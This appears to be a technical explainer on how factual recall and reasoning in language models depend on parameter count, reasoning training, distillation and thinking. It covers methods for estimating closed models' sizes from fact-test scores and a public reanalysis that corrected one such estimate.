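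If the law applied to factual recall, a new model should match a model twice its size released three and a half months earlier. In the set of 100 dated open models that Li used for this comparison, a tenfold increase in size added 14.9 points, so a doubling added 14.9 × log<sub>10</sub>(2), or about 4.5 points. A gain of 4.5 points every three and a half months would be 1.3 points a month at any fixed size.

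Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, a tenth of the predicted rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.33, so the data are consistent with no gain. Leaving out the six smallest models raised the estimate to 0.20 points a month, which was close to statistical significance but still far below the prediction. The models dated from September 2023 to June 2026. Under the law, density would have doubled about nine times in that period.

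By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed model size across 30 open models. At that rate, a model with 33 billion parameters would score 24 points higher than one of the same size released a year earlier. Scores on MMLU rose by 0.6 points a month, and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more reasoning, rose by 0.8.

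The difference probably arises because methods, unlike arbitrary facts, can be reused. A model that learns a better way to set up a physics problem can use it on thousands of problems, and the method takes up little space. Developers have found many ways to teach such methods, including reasoning training and training small models on the output of larger ones. But better training doesn't remove the need to store each founding date.

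That argument explains why recall can't keep doubling, but it doesn't fully explain why recall stayed flat. Judging by Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, developers could have raised recall with cleaner data and more repetition. Perhaps they had little reason to, since a search engine can supply obscure facts. It may also be that recall rose a little but a growing tendency to refuse questions hid the gain.

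Li's most robust finding is the absence of a clear trend. The LessWrong reviewers repeated the analysis adjusting for developer and model family, excluding models that could think, excluding the open reference models, and using two scoring methods. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero every time, whereas the Densing Law predicts about 1.2 points. The reviewers also noted that Xiao and colleagues never intended the law to cover factual recall, so Li's result limits the law's scope without refuting it.

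SimpleQA should behave like Li's test, since its questions also need little reasoning. Its scores rose by only 0.03 points a month at fixed size, but Li had just ten open models with both a published score and a known size. Li's own test explains 99% of the variation among those ten models, compared with 91% in the full set, so a sample this small can make the fit look better than it is. The SimpleQA result is consistent with the idea that recall doesn't improve at a fixed size, but adds little evidence for it.

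### From a score to a size

To estimate the size of a closed model, Li turns the equation round. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so

log<sub>10</sub>(*N*) = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 ≈ 3.67

which gives *N* ≈ 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion parameters. The 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The estimated size grows exponentially with the score, so one extra percentage point raises the estimate by about 16%, and five points double it. Estimates above a trillion parameters are especially uncertain because Li had only two sizes of open model at or above that level to fit the line, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and the trillion-parameter Kimi models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be a good test of whether the line holds at larger sizes, but it isn't among the 93 models.

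V4 Pro itself shows how badly an estimate can go wrong. It scored 60.1% with thinking off and 77.3% with thinking on (Li gives the gain as 17.3 points, before rounding). The parameters are the same in both settings, but the gain multiplies the estimated size by

10<sup>0.173 / 0.159</sup> ≈ 12

V4 Pro's estimated size rises from 181 billion parameters with thinking off to 2.2 trillion with thinking on, while its true size is 1.6 trillion. The lower estimate is also far below the one for its sibling V4 Flash, whose score of 74.8% implies 1.5 trillion parameters, although Flash has only about 285 billion.

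Much of V4 Pro's gain probably came from answering more questions. In the fifth tier, it left well over half the questions unanswered with thinking off and hardly any with thinking on. Correct answers rose from 34% to 84% of the tier's questions, and wrong answers from 2% to 12%.

Li compared 30 pairs of results from models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the score in 18 pairs, and the average change over all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points, enough to raise an estimated size by about 40%. V4 Pro had the largest gain, 17.3 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest loss, 11.0 points, which would cut its estimated size to about a fifth of the estimate without thinking. It also declined far more questions when it was thinking. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% either way.

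The gains were largest in the third and fourth tiers and vanished in the seventh. This suggests that thinking helps a model produce facts it already holds but can't supply facts it never stored. Results from OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computation on each answer, also fit this explanation, as GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro each scored only about one point higher than the ordinary versions.

The GPT-5 comparison is more useful than most because the two versions probably share their parameters. When both got an obscure question wrong without refusing, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. Models from different developers usually had no wrong answers in common. Comparing wrong answers can help show whether a new release is a retrained model or an old one with a different setting, but there are often too few shared errors to be sure.

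### Three estimates for GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's test deducted a point for each wrong answer, to discourage guessing. Suppose a small model gets 10 of the 200 questions in a hard tier right, gets 150 wrong and skips the rest. Its score is (10 − 150) / 200, or −70%. According to Li's paper, such scores stayed negative, but the LessWrong reviewers found that the code replaced them with zero.

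Small models guess a lot on hard questions, so this undisclosed floor raised their scores much more than those of large models. That made the fitted line flatter, and on a flatter line a high score corresponds to a much larger model. According to Li, removing only the floor cuts the estimate for GPT-5.5 without thinking from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion parameters.

The reviewers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. Most of these concerned computer scientists who share a name with another researcher, so the question could refer to either person. One asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh and listed Keokradong as the answer, although newer surveys suggest Saka Haphong is higher. The reviewers noticed other unclear questions that they could not remove automatically, such as one about the founding year of Oxford University, where teaching began by 1096 but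 the royal charter came in 1248.

With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion.

| Analysis | Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, April 2026 | 1 point | Raised to zero | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| LessWrong reanalysis | 1 point | Kept | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised | None | Cannot occur | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

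The corrected figure may not be more accurate. Removing the floor made the line fit the open models worse, with *R*² falling from 0.917 to 0.815 and the prediction interval widening from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. A commenter on LessWrong objected that any scoring formula is arbitrary, so it was odd to prefer the one that predicted known sizes less well. The reviewers took their 1.5 trillion as evidence that the method depends too heavily on how the analyst scores the answers, and said they were not confident in the estimate itself. They still thought the underlying idea was sound and worth a more careful attempt.

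Li accepted the criticism in a reply on LessWrong, explaining that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, to test what the agents could do, and that nobody had reviewed the work before its release. Li listed estimates of GPT-5.5's size ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the penalty, whether the floor was applied, and whether the line was fitted to all open models or only to mixture-of-experts models. Li wrote that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

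The revised paper drops the penalty, so a tier score can't be negative and the floor makes no difference. It also leaves out 89 questions that Li's audit found ambiguous, and it gives a size band for each closed model. The bands are wide and overlap heavily. Claude Fable 5 is at 1.1 to 11.2 trillion parameters, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.9 to 9.6 trillion and Grok 4 at 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion for Grok 4 falls inside its band, but the band is wide enough to include almost any plausible figure.

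Dropping the penalty removes one arbitrary choice, but it favours models that guess. With no penalty, GPT-4.1 appears to have 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7, with thinking off, 538 billion. With a one-point penalty and the floor, both appear to have 1.2 trillion. A change in scoring alone can therefore remove a fourfold difference between two models' estimated sizes.

### Why some Claude models look small

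With thinking off, the size estimates for Opus, Anthropic's largest line of models, fall by more than four fifths in two releases, from 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the later models refusing more questions. In the fifth tier, Opus 4.6 declined about one question in six and Opus 4.8 declined roughly half.

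From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, the overall score fell from 72.6% to 51.1%, and the share of fifth-tier questions that the model declined to answer rose from 15% to 85%. On Li's line, the two overall scores correspond to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters.

This scoring treats a refusal the same as ignorance, as AIMS's *IKP*, an entry in a Stanford database of AI tests, also notes. All 345 questions about computer scientists tell the model to say so if it doesn't know the person, and a cautious model may do so when it is only fairly sure. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. But Sonnet 4's refusals don't prove that it still holds the facts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recall, because a smaller model that knew less could also refuse more often.

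### Other ways to estimate size

An older approach estimates size from a model's speed and price. Generating each token means reading the active parameters from memory, so a fast, cheap model probably has few of them. An analyst who assumes a type of chip can estimate how many active parameters would produce the observed speed at that price. The estimate also depends on how far the company has rounded the parameters, how many users it serves at once and how much profit it makes, none of which it normally discloses. Li argues that these unknowns can put the estimate off by more than a factor of two, but concedes that the interval from the fact test is wider still. Speed mainly indicates the number of active parameters, while recall depends more on the total, so the two methods may give different answers for a mixture-of-experts model without either being wrong.

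*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, a method that estimates a model's size from its response time and the probabilities it reports for its output tokens. On open models of more than 3 billion parameters, the estimates were off by about 53% on average. The method works only with services that reveal those probabilities, and it is very expensive because it uses more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters.

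*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses memorised text instead of factual questions. The method gives a model short fragments of 37 famous works, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asks for the next word. Nearly every large training corpus contains these works many times, so differences in training data should matter less than they do for obscure facts. The results support this assumption, since the ranking of famous texts from easiest to hardest to continue was similar across models (average rank correlation 0.91), while the ranking of four obscure texts varied much more (0.43).

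Nikolić combined the results into a single index and fitted a curve to 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token. Each time a model was left out of the fit, the curve predicted its size to within a factor of two. Mixture-of-experts models don't follow the same curve, so the method gives only a lower bound for them. This bound is half the size the curve predicts or the size of the largest of the 19 models that the new model clearly beats, whichever is greater.

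The lower bounds held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models in the test, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, so equal bounds are weak evidence of equal sizes. Four of these models have a bound of 111 billion parameters, and their true sizes range from 397 billion to a trillion. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 also have a bound of 111 billion, which is weak support for Nikolić's inference that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger.

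Lower bounds are more useful for ruling out estimates that are much too small. They are also less sensitive to refusals, because the method asks only for the next word and one of its prompts tells the model to guess if unsure. The bound for Claude Opus 4.6 is 433 billion parameters, consistent with Li's estimate of 1.3 trillion. The bound for Claude Sonnet 4 is 405 billion, about eight times the 49 billion that Li's line gives. Even allowing for error in both methods, that gap suggests that Sonnet 4 scored low on the fact test mostly because it refused to answer, rather than because it has few parameters.

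## Which abilities grow with size, and which with reasoning training?

Open models of a given size have hardly improved at recalling obscure facts, while their scores on reasoning tests have risen quickly. This suggests that recall depends mainly on size and reasoning mainly on training, but the evidence comes from comparing dozens of models that differ in many ways. A better test changes either the size or the thinking and keeps everything else as similar as possible.

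### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, which answers without reasoning first. The company already had two models with reasoning training, o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI published scores on SimpleQA, the GPQA science questions and the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem American mathematics contest for school students.

| Model | Thinks first | SimpleQA (facts) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
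|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | No | 62.5% | 36.7% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 38.2% | 9.3% | 53.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 47% | not given | not given |
| o3-mini | Yes | 15% | 87.3% | 79.7% |

GPT-4.5 beat o3-mini by 47.5 points on facts and lost to it by 50.6 points on mathematics. On GPQA, which needs both knowledge and reasoning, o3-mini led by only 8.3 points. Refusals can't explain GPT-4.5's lead over o1 on facts. o1 got 44% of the SimpleQA questions wrong and left about 9% unanswered. Even if it had got all the unanswered ones right, it would have scored only 56%, still below GPT-4.5. OpenAI (2025) found a similar gap in GPT-4.5's system card, which reports its safety tests. On questions about people, GPT-4.5 scored 78%, o1 55% and GPT-4o 28%.

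We would expect this pattern if size helps recall and reasoning training helps mathematics, but the comparison can't establish that either does. OpenAI didn't disclose any of the models' sizes. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4.5* guessed that the model had 5 to 7 trillion parameters, but warned that no leaked information supports this. The guess assumes that OpenAI used about ten times GPT-4's computation, split into five times the parameters and twice the data. If OpenAI did double the data, that may explain some of the extra facts the model recalled.

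Scaling up pretraining also made GPT-4.5 much better than GPT-4o at tasks other than factual recall. Its AIME score was four times GPT-4o's, with neither model reasoning before it answered. In programming, how it compared with o3-mini depended on the test. o3-mini scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixes to real software (61.0% against 38.0%), but GPT-4.5 scored higher on SWE-Lancer Diamond, which consists of freelance programming jobs (32.6% against 10.8%).

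### DeepSeek V4, with two sizes and several thinking levels

DeepSeek's V4 models, Pro and Flash, allow a much cleaner comparison. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 5.6 times Flash's 284 billion. DeepSeek (2026) trained them with largely the same methods on nearly the same amount of text (33 trillion tokens for Pro and 32 trillion for Flash), and its technical report gives both models' scores at each thinking level. The table shows their scores at the lowest and highest levels on SimpleQA Verified, the 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

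| Test and model | Thinking off | Maximum thinking | Gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SimpleQA Verified** | | | |
| Flash | 23.1% | 34.1% | 11.0 |
| Pro | 45.0% | 57.9% | 12.9 |
| Gain from size | 21.9 | 23.8 | |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | |
| Flash | 55.2% | 91.6% | 36.4 |
| Pro | 56.8% | 93.5% | 36.7 |
| Gain from size | 1.6 | 1.9 | |

The *main effect* of size on a test is the average of its two gains from size, and the main effect of thinking is the average of its two gains from thinking. The *interaction* is how much more the larger model gains from thinking than the smaller one does. In percentage points:

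| Effect | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Size | (21.9 + 23.8) / 2 ≈ 22.9 | (1.6 + 1.9) / 2 ≈ 1.8 |
| Thinking | (11.0 + 12.9) / 2 ≈ 12.0 | (36.4 + 36.7) / 2 ≈ 36.6 |
| Interaction | 12.9 − 11.0 = 1.9 | 36.7 − 36.4 = 0.3 |

Thinking adds 12 points on facts, probably because it helps a model recall facts it already stores, but the larger size adds about twice as much. Even with maximum thinking, Flash recalls fewer facts than Pro does with thinking off. On programming problems, thinking improves scores about 20 times as much as the larger size does. The interactions between size and thinking are small, so their effects roughly add up.

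LiveCodeBench may understate how much size helps reasoning, because both models score above 90% with maximum thinking, which leaves little room for a difference. On Apex Shortlist, a harder set of mathematics problems, Pro solves 85.5% at the middle thinking level and Flash solves 72.1%. Flash reaches 85.7% with maximum thinking. A larger model can therefore reason better at a given thinking level, but on this test a smaller one can make up the difference by thinking for longer.

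Size also matters less when the facts are easier. On Chinese-SimpleQA, the main effect of size is only 4.9 points, compared with 8.0 for thinking. Even Flash with thinking off gets 71.5%, which leaves a larger model less room to improve.

These figures show the effect of switching thinking on, not the effect of reasoning training, because both settings use parameters that have been through the same later training. The base models show performance before that training. On SimpleQA Verified, Flash's base model scored 30.1% and Pro's 55.2%, so the whole gap between them existed by the end of pretraining. All the later training plus maximum thinking added only 4.0 points for Flash and 2.7 for Pro. The base models were given 25 example questions first, so differences of a few points don't mean much. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the two base models were only 7 points apart.

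Factual recall doesn't depend on parameter count alone, though. The base model of DeepSeek's previous release, V3.2, has 671 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Flash, but scored slightly lower on SimpleQA Verified, at 28.3%. DeepSeek credits Flash's better results to its architecture, data and training.

### Better training without a bigger model

DeepSeek has since improved Flash twice. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, the company fine-tuned the model again and left the architecture unchanged. NVIDIA's page for the new version shows Flash rising from 61.8% to 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, ahead of the original version of Pro at 72.1%. In this test, a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Flash had trailed Pro on the hardest tasks of this sort, which looked like a benefit of size. Some of that gap evidently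 came from training, though some may still come from size, since DeepSeek's latest figure for Pro is 87.9%.

The other improvement, V4.1 Flash, is a new, larger model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a separate lookup memory (DeepSeek, 2026). The table compares it with the two V4 models. The SimpleQA Verified scores are for the base models, and the other scores are for the finished models with thinking set to maximum.

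| Test | V4 Flash (284 billion) | V4.1 Flash (552 billion) | V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 30.1% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions | 37.8% | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.9% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| MathArena Apex (mathematics) | 58.6% | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 3289 | 3471 | 3348 |

V4.1 Flash has about a third of Pro's parameters but matches or beats it on mathematics and programming. It trails Pro on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which test academic knowledge as well as reasoning, and it trails by the most on simple factual recall.

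V4.1 Flash's recall is about what its size would predict. A straight line between V4 Flash and Pro, with size on a logarithmic axis, predicts a score of about 40% for a model with 552 billion parameters, or 44% if we also count the lookup memory, for a total of 748 billion. The actual score was 42.3%. A line through two points is weak evidence, especially as V4.1 Flash trained on about 40% more tokens and on better-filtered text. But those changes, together with newer post-training, brought its mathematics up to Pro's level without doing the same for its recall.

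### What reinforcement learning changes

Reasoning training works on the model's own attempts. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for V4, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. A program checks each one and gives it a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

advantage = (*r* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

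Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. Over many problems, habits that tend to produce right answers, such as checking a result or trying another approach, become more common.

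If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out. This happens most often on the hardest problems, which the model most needs to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has only a 0.8% chance of containing a success.

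Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts. A model that hasn't stored a town's founding date has to guess the right year before there is anything to reward. Each reward carries at most one bit of information, whereas a single sentence of pretraining text can state the date.

### Does it add new abilities?

Reasoning training may add no new abilities and only make existing ones more reliable, if it can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models and their reasoning-trained versions many attempts at each problem. If the training adds abilities, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model can't solve however often it tries.

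They took up to 1,024 answers per problem from models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. From *n* answers, of which *c* were correct, they estimated

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* include at least one correct one.

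The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows one 7-billion-parameter model's results over the course of training, tested on 821 competition problems that it didn't train on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
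| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model almost three times as likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but reduced the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts by 5 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by another team solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

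With so many attempts, a model could get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked numbers at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests.

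Some of the gain on a single attempt may have little to do with reasoning. The base models had no examples to follow and often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers, so the training may have partly taught them how to present an answer.

Several replies argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving others it had solved before, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. This is good evidence that the total alone is misleading, but weaker evidence of new abilities, because a problem that a model solves on average once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256.

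*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also recommends counting the problems a model can no longer solve after training. In its experiments, on one model family and two mathematics tests, a method designed to protect rarely solved problems did better mostly because fewer problems became unsolvable for the model.

Cai and colleagues got a clearer improvement by combining reinforcement learning with a teacher's solutions. For each of five models, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. They trained the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning, and repeated the process for three rounds. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings.

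Longer training may also help. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues mathematically that improving a model's results with one attempt worsens its results with many, but it cites work by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training kept the trained model ahead of the base model. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually let their models overtake the base models.

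Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps the model can already do, and that these combine into solutions the base model never produced. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will get all ten right about six times in a million, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises each step to 80%, the model will solve the problem in about 11% of attempts. We could call this sharpening, because the base model could already do each step some of the time, or a new ability, because it almost never solved the whole problem.

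The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that fits most of these results: reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but may add new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the first part of this for arithmetic. It found that training changed the model's final choice of output but not its internal representations of reasoning errors.

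I find the case for "mostly sharpening" persuasive for small models with ordinary training. It applies much less to the leading models, which developers train for far longer and on a wider range of tasks.

 DeepSeek reports that V4.1 Flash kept improving on programming tasks as it added more reinforcement learning.

### Passing reasoning to a smaller model

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes complete step-by-step solutions and the student learns to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. The student can therefore learn from steps it would never have tried by itself, which is very difficult with reinforcement learning alone.

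Yue and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with distillation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. As usual, the version trained with reinforcement learning beat the base model when each had few attempts at a problem, but lost its lead when they had many. A version distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than the base model at every number of attempts. The comparison covers only one student model and one teacher, and the two versions learned from different data, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other models.

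The experiment by Cai and colleagues shows that a student may need little training material. The teacher supplied solutions to 60 problems, 20 per round, and the student gained 9.8 points on other problems, from AIME and a set of 500 competition questions. The choice of training problems probably contributed to the gain too. But learning the founding dates of 60 towns would not have taught the student the founding date of any other town.

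A small model can learn facts from a teacher model, but the teacher has to write out each fact, probably many times, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed many exposures to store facts well. Worked mathematics solutions contain few facts about subjects such as Colombian towns, so a student trained on them learns the teacher's methods but very little of its factual knowledge. This would explain why o3-mini is excellent at mathematics but gets only 15% on SimpleQA, though OpenAI hasn't said how it trained the model.

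DeepSeek's choice of tests for V4.1 Flash fits this account. The last stage of training distilled more than 40 teacher models into one, but the company still tested the finished model mainly on reasoning and agent tasks, explaining that performance on knowledge-heavy tests is "largely determined by pretraining".

### Why reasoning still needs knowledge

In an interview on the day of GPT-4.5's release, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that reasoning needs knowledge to build on (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, 2025). If he is right, a developer could not skip the knowledge and train only the reasoning. Chen also expected OpenAI's later reasoning models to draw on GPT-4.5's knowledge.

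The way reinforcement learning works supports Chen's view, because the model learns from its own correct answers. A model that knows no algebra will fail every algebra problem and so have no correct answers to learn from. Interconnects also reports that, in DeepSeek's work on R1 and in later research, reinforcement learning worked better on larger models.

But reasoning mostly needs knowledge that appears in a great many documents, such as definitions, theorems and standard programming techniques, so even a fairly small model can learn it. Hardly any reasoning problem depends on the rare facts that fill up a giant model, such as Motavita's founding date. That would explain why V4.1 Flash can match Pro on mathematics while recalling far fewer facts.

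Performance on specialist work is harder to attribute to either size or reasoning training, because the work can require reasoning about facts that few documents contain. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1 Flash still trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge. V4.1 Flash scored 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 89.1%, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes such tasks, it scored 31.2% and Opus 5 scored 51.8%. Size can't be the whole explanation, since V4 Pro has almost three times as many parameters as V4.1 Flash and scored only 12.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

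## Can thinking longer recover facts a model already holds?

Switching on thinking raised DeepSeek V4's scores on SimpleQA Verified by about 12 points, although the parameters stayed the same and few of the questions need reasoning. In experiments on other models, thinking often brought out stored facts that a direct answer missed. A model can therefore score higher on a fact test without storing more facts, and a low score may mean that it failed to recall facts it does store.

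When a model gets a factual question wrong, the fact may be missing from its parameters, or it may be there but inaccessible. Allen-Zhu and Li produced an extreme case of inaccessible facts by training models on biographies of invented people. Models that saw each biography in only one wording stored the details but could hardly answer questions about them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues from Google Research and the Technion in Israel measured how often each problem occurs with real facts. They call missing facts "empty shelves" and inaccessible ones "lost keys".

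### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and had a language model write ten questions about each. One fact is that bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact. The model gets the encyclopedia text up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words, and either continues it or answers a question about it. For the band Love and Money, the text breaks off at "along with bassist". Four more questions test recall without the text. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two name the bassist and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

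The team put every question to 13 Google and OpenAI models eight times, with thinking on and off, and had a language model grade the roughly 4.5 million answers. A question's grade is

*g* = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Partial answers and refusals don't count, so a cautious model doesn't lose marks for them as it does on SimpleQA. A model has encoded a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on either encoding question with thinking off. It *knows* the fact if *g* is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues deliberately made the standard for knowing stricter, because one success is enough to show that a model has stored a fact, but dependable recall shouldn't vary with the wording or direction of the question.

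These tests sort facts into five profiles. The table illustrates each profile with the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. It also gives the share of all facts in each profile for two models.

| Profile | Example | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | The model completes the text about Oasis and answers the questions at once | 72.2% | 61.6% |
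| Recall with thinking | It completes the text but answers the questions only after thinking about the band's early days in Manchester | 14.9% | 21.5% |
| Recall failure | It completes the text but fails on the questions even after thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| Encoding failure | It can neither complete the text nor answer the questions | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Inference without encoding | It can't complete the text, but works out the answer from the band's origins in Manchester and the Boardwalk's history of hosting new bands | 0.3% | 0.8% |

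Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. With thinking off, the share of all facts that were encoded but not recalled was 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. With thinking on, these shares fell to 11% and 12%.

Thinking therefore recovered about 60% of the encoded facts these two models couldn't recall directly. Across all the models trained to think, the range was 40% to 65%. For facts the models hadn't encoded, the range was only 5% to 15% (or up to 20%, according to another passage in the paper). This contrast is good evidence that thinking mostly brings out stored facts instead of deriving new ones. But the figure for unencoded facts is unreliable for the best models, because Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 such facts.

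### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues measured how well known a fact is by the number of visits to its Wikipedia page. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking raised recall by 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 points for rare ones, which cut the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

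The largest current models seem to have more trouble recalling rare facts than storing them. A rare fact probably appears in only a few wordings, which would make it hard to recall for the same reason as Allen-Zhu and Li's single-wording biographies. Kandpal and colleagues found that models do badly on facts that few training documents mention, and such results are usually taken to mean that the facts are missing. This is often true of smaller models. Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, had a much larger gap in encoding between popular and rare facts than Gemini 3 Pro.

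GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text, but 74% when the question reversed it. Thinking narrowed this gap from 9 points to 2. On the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer when the question is reversed. The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a model can eliminate options. For example, one question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. Friends Again is one of the four options, so a model can rule it out from the wording of the question.

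### Larger models also recall more of what they store

Calderon and colleagues' tests of four sizes of Gemma 3 show how storage and recall change with model size. The last column below is the share of facts each model directly recalled divided by the share it had encoded.

| Gemma 3 model | Encoded | Encoded and directly recalled | Recalled, as a share of encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 0.9% | 6% |
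| 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.4% | 24% |
| 12 billion | 63.8% | 23.6% | 37% |
| 27 billion | 76.4% | 36.2% | 47% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the share of facts the model had failed to encode fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it had encoded but couldn't directly recall rose from about 14% to 40%. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that greater size improves storage but not necessarily recall. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, quotes Calderon as saying of the usual remedies, a larger model or more data, that "if the facts are already encoded, neither helps."

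The table suggests that size helps with recall as well as storage. A model can fail to recall only facts it has encoded, so one that encodes five times as many has many more chances to fail. As a share of encoded facts, direct recall rose from 6% to 47%. The true improvement may be larger, because the extra facts that the bigger models encoded were probably harder. The four models may also differ in their training data, so size may not account for all of the improvement.

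### Why thinking helps when there is nothing to work out

It isn't obvious why thinking should help a model remember where a band first played. But Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made models trained to do it more consistent, so they gave the right answer in a larger share of their eight attempts. This suggests that thinking doesn't just make the answers more varied, which could make at least one of the eight more likely to be right but wouldn't make the model more consistent.

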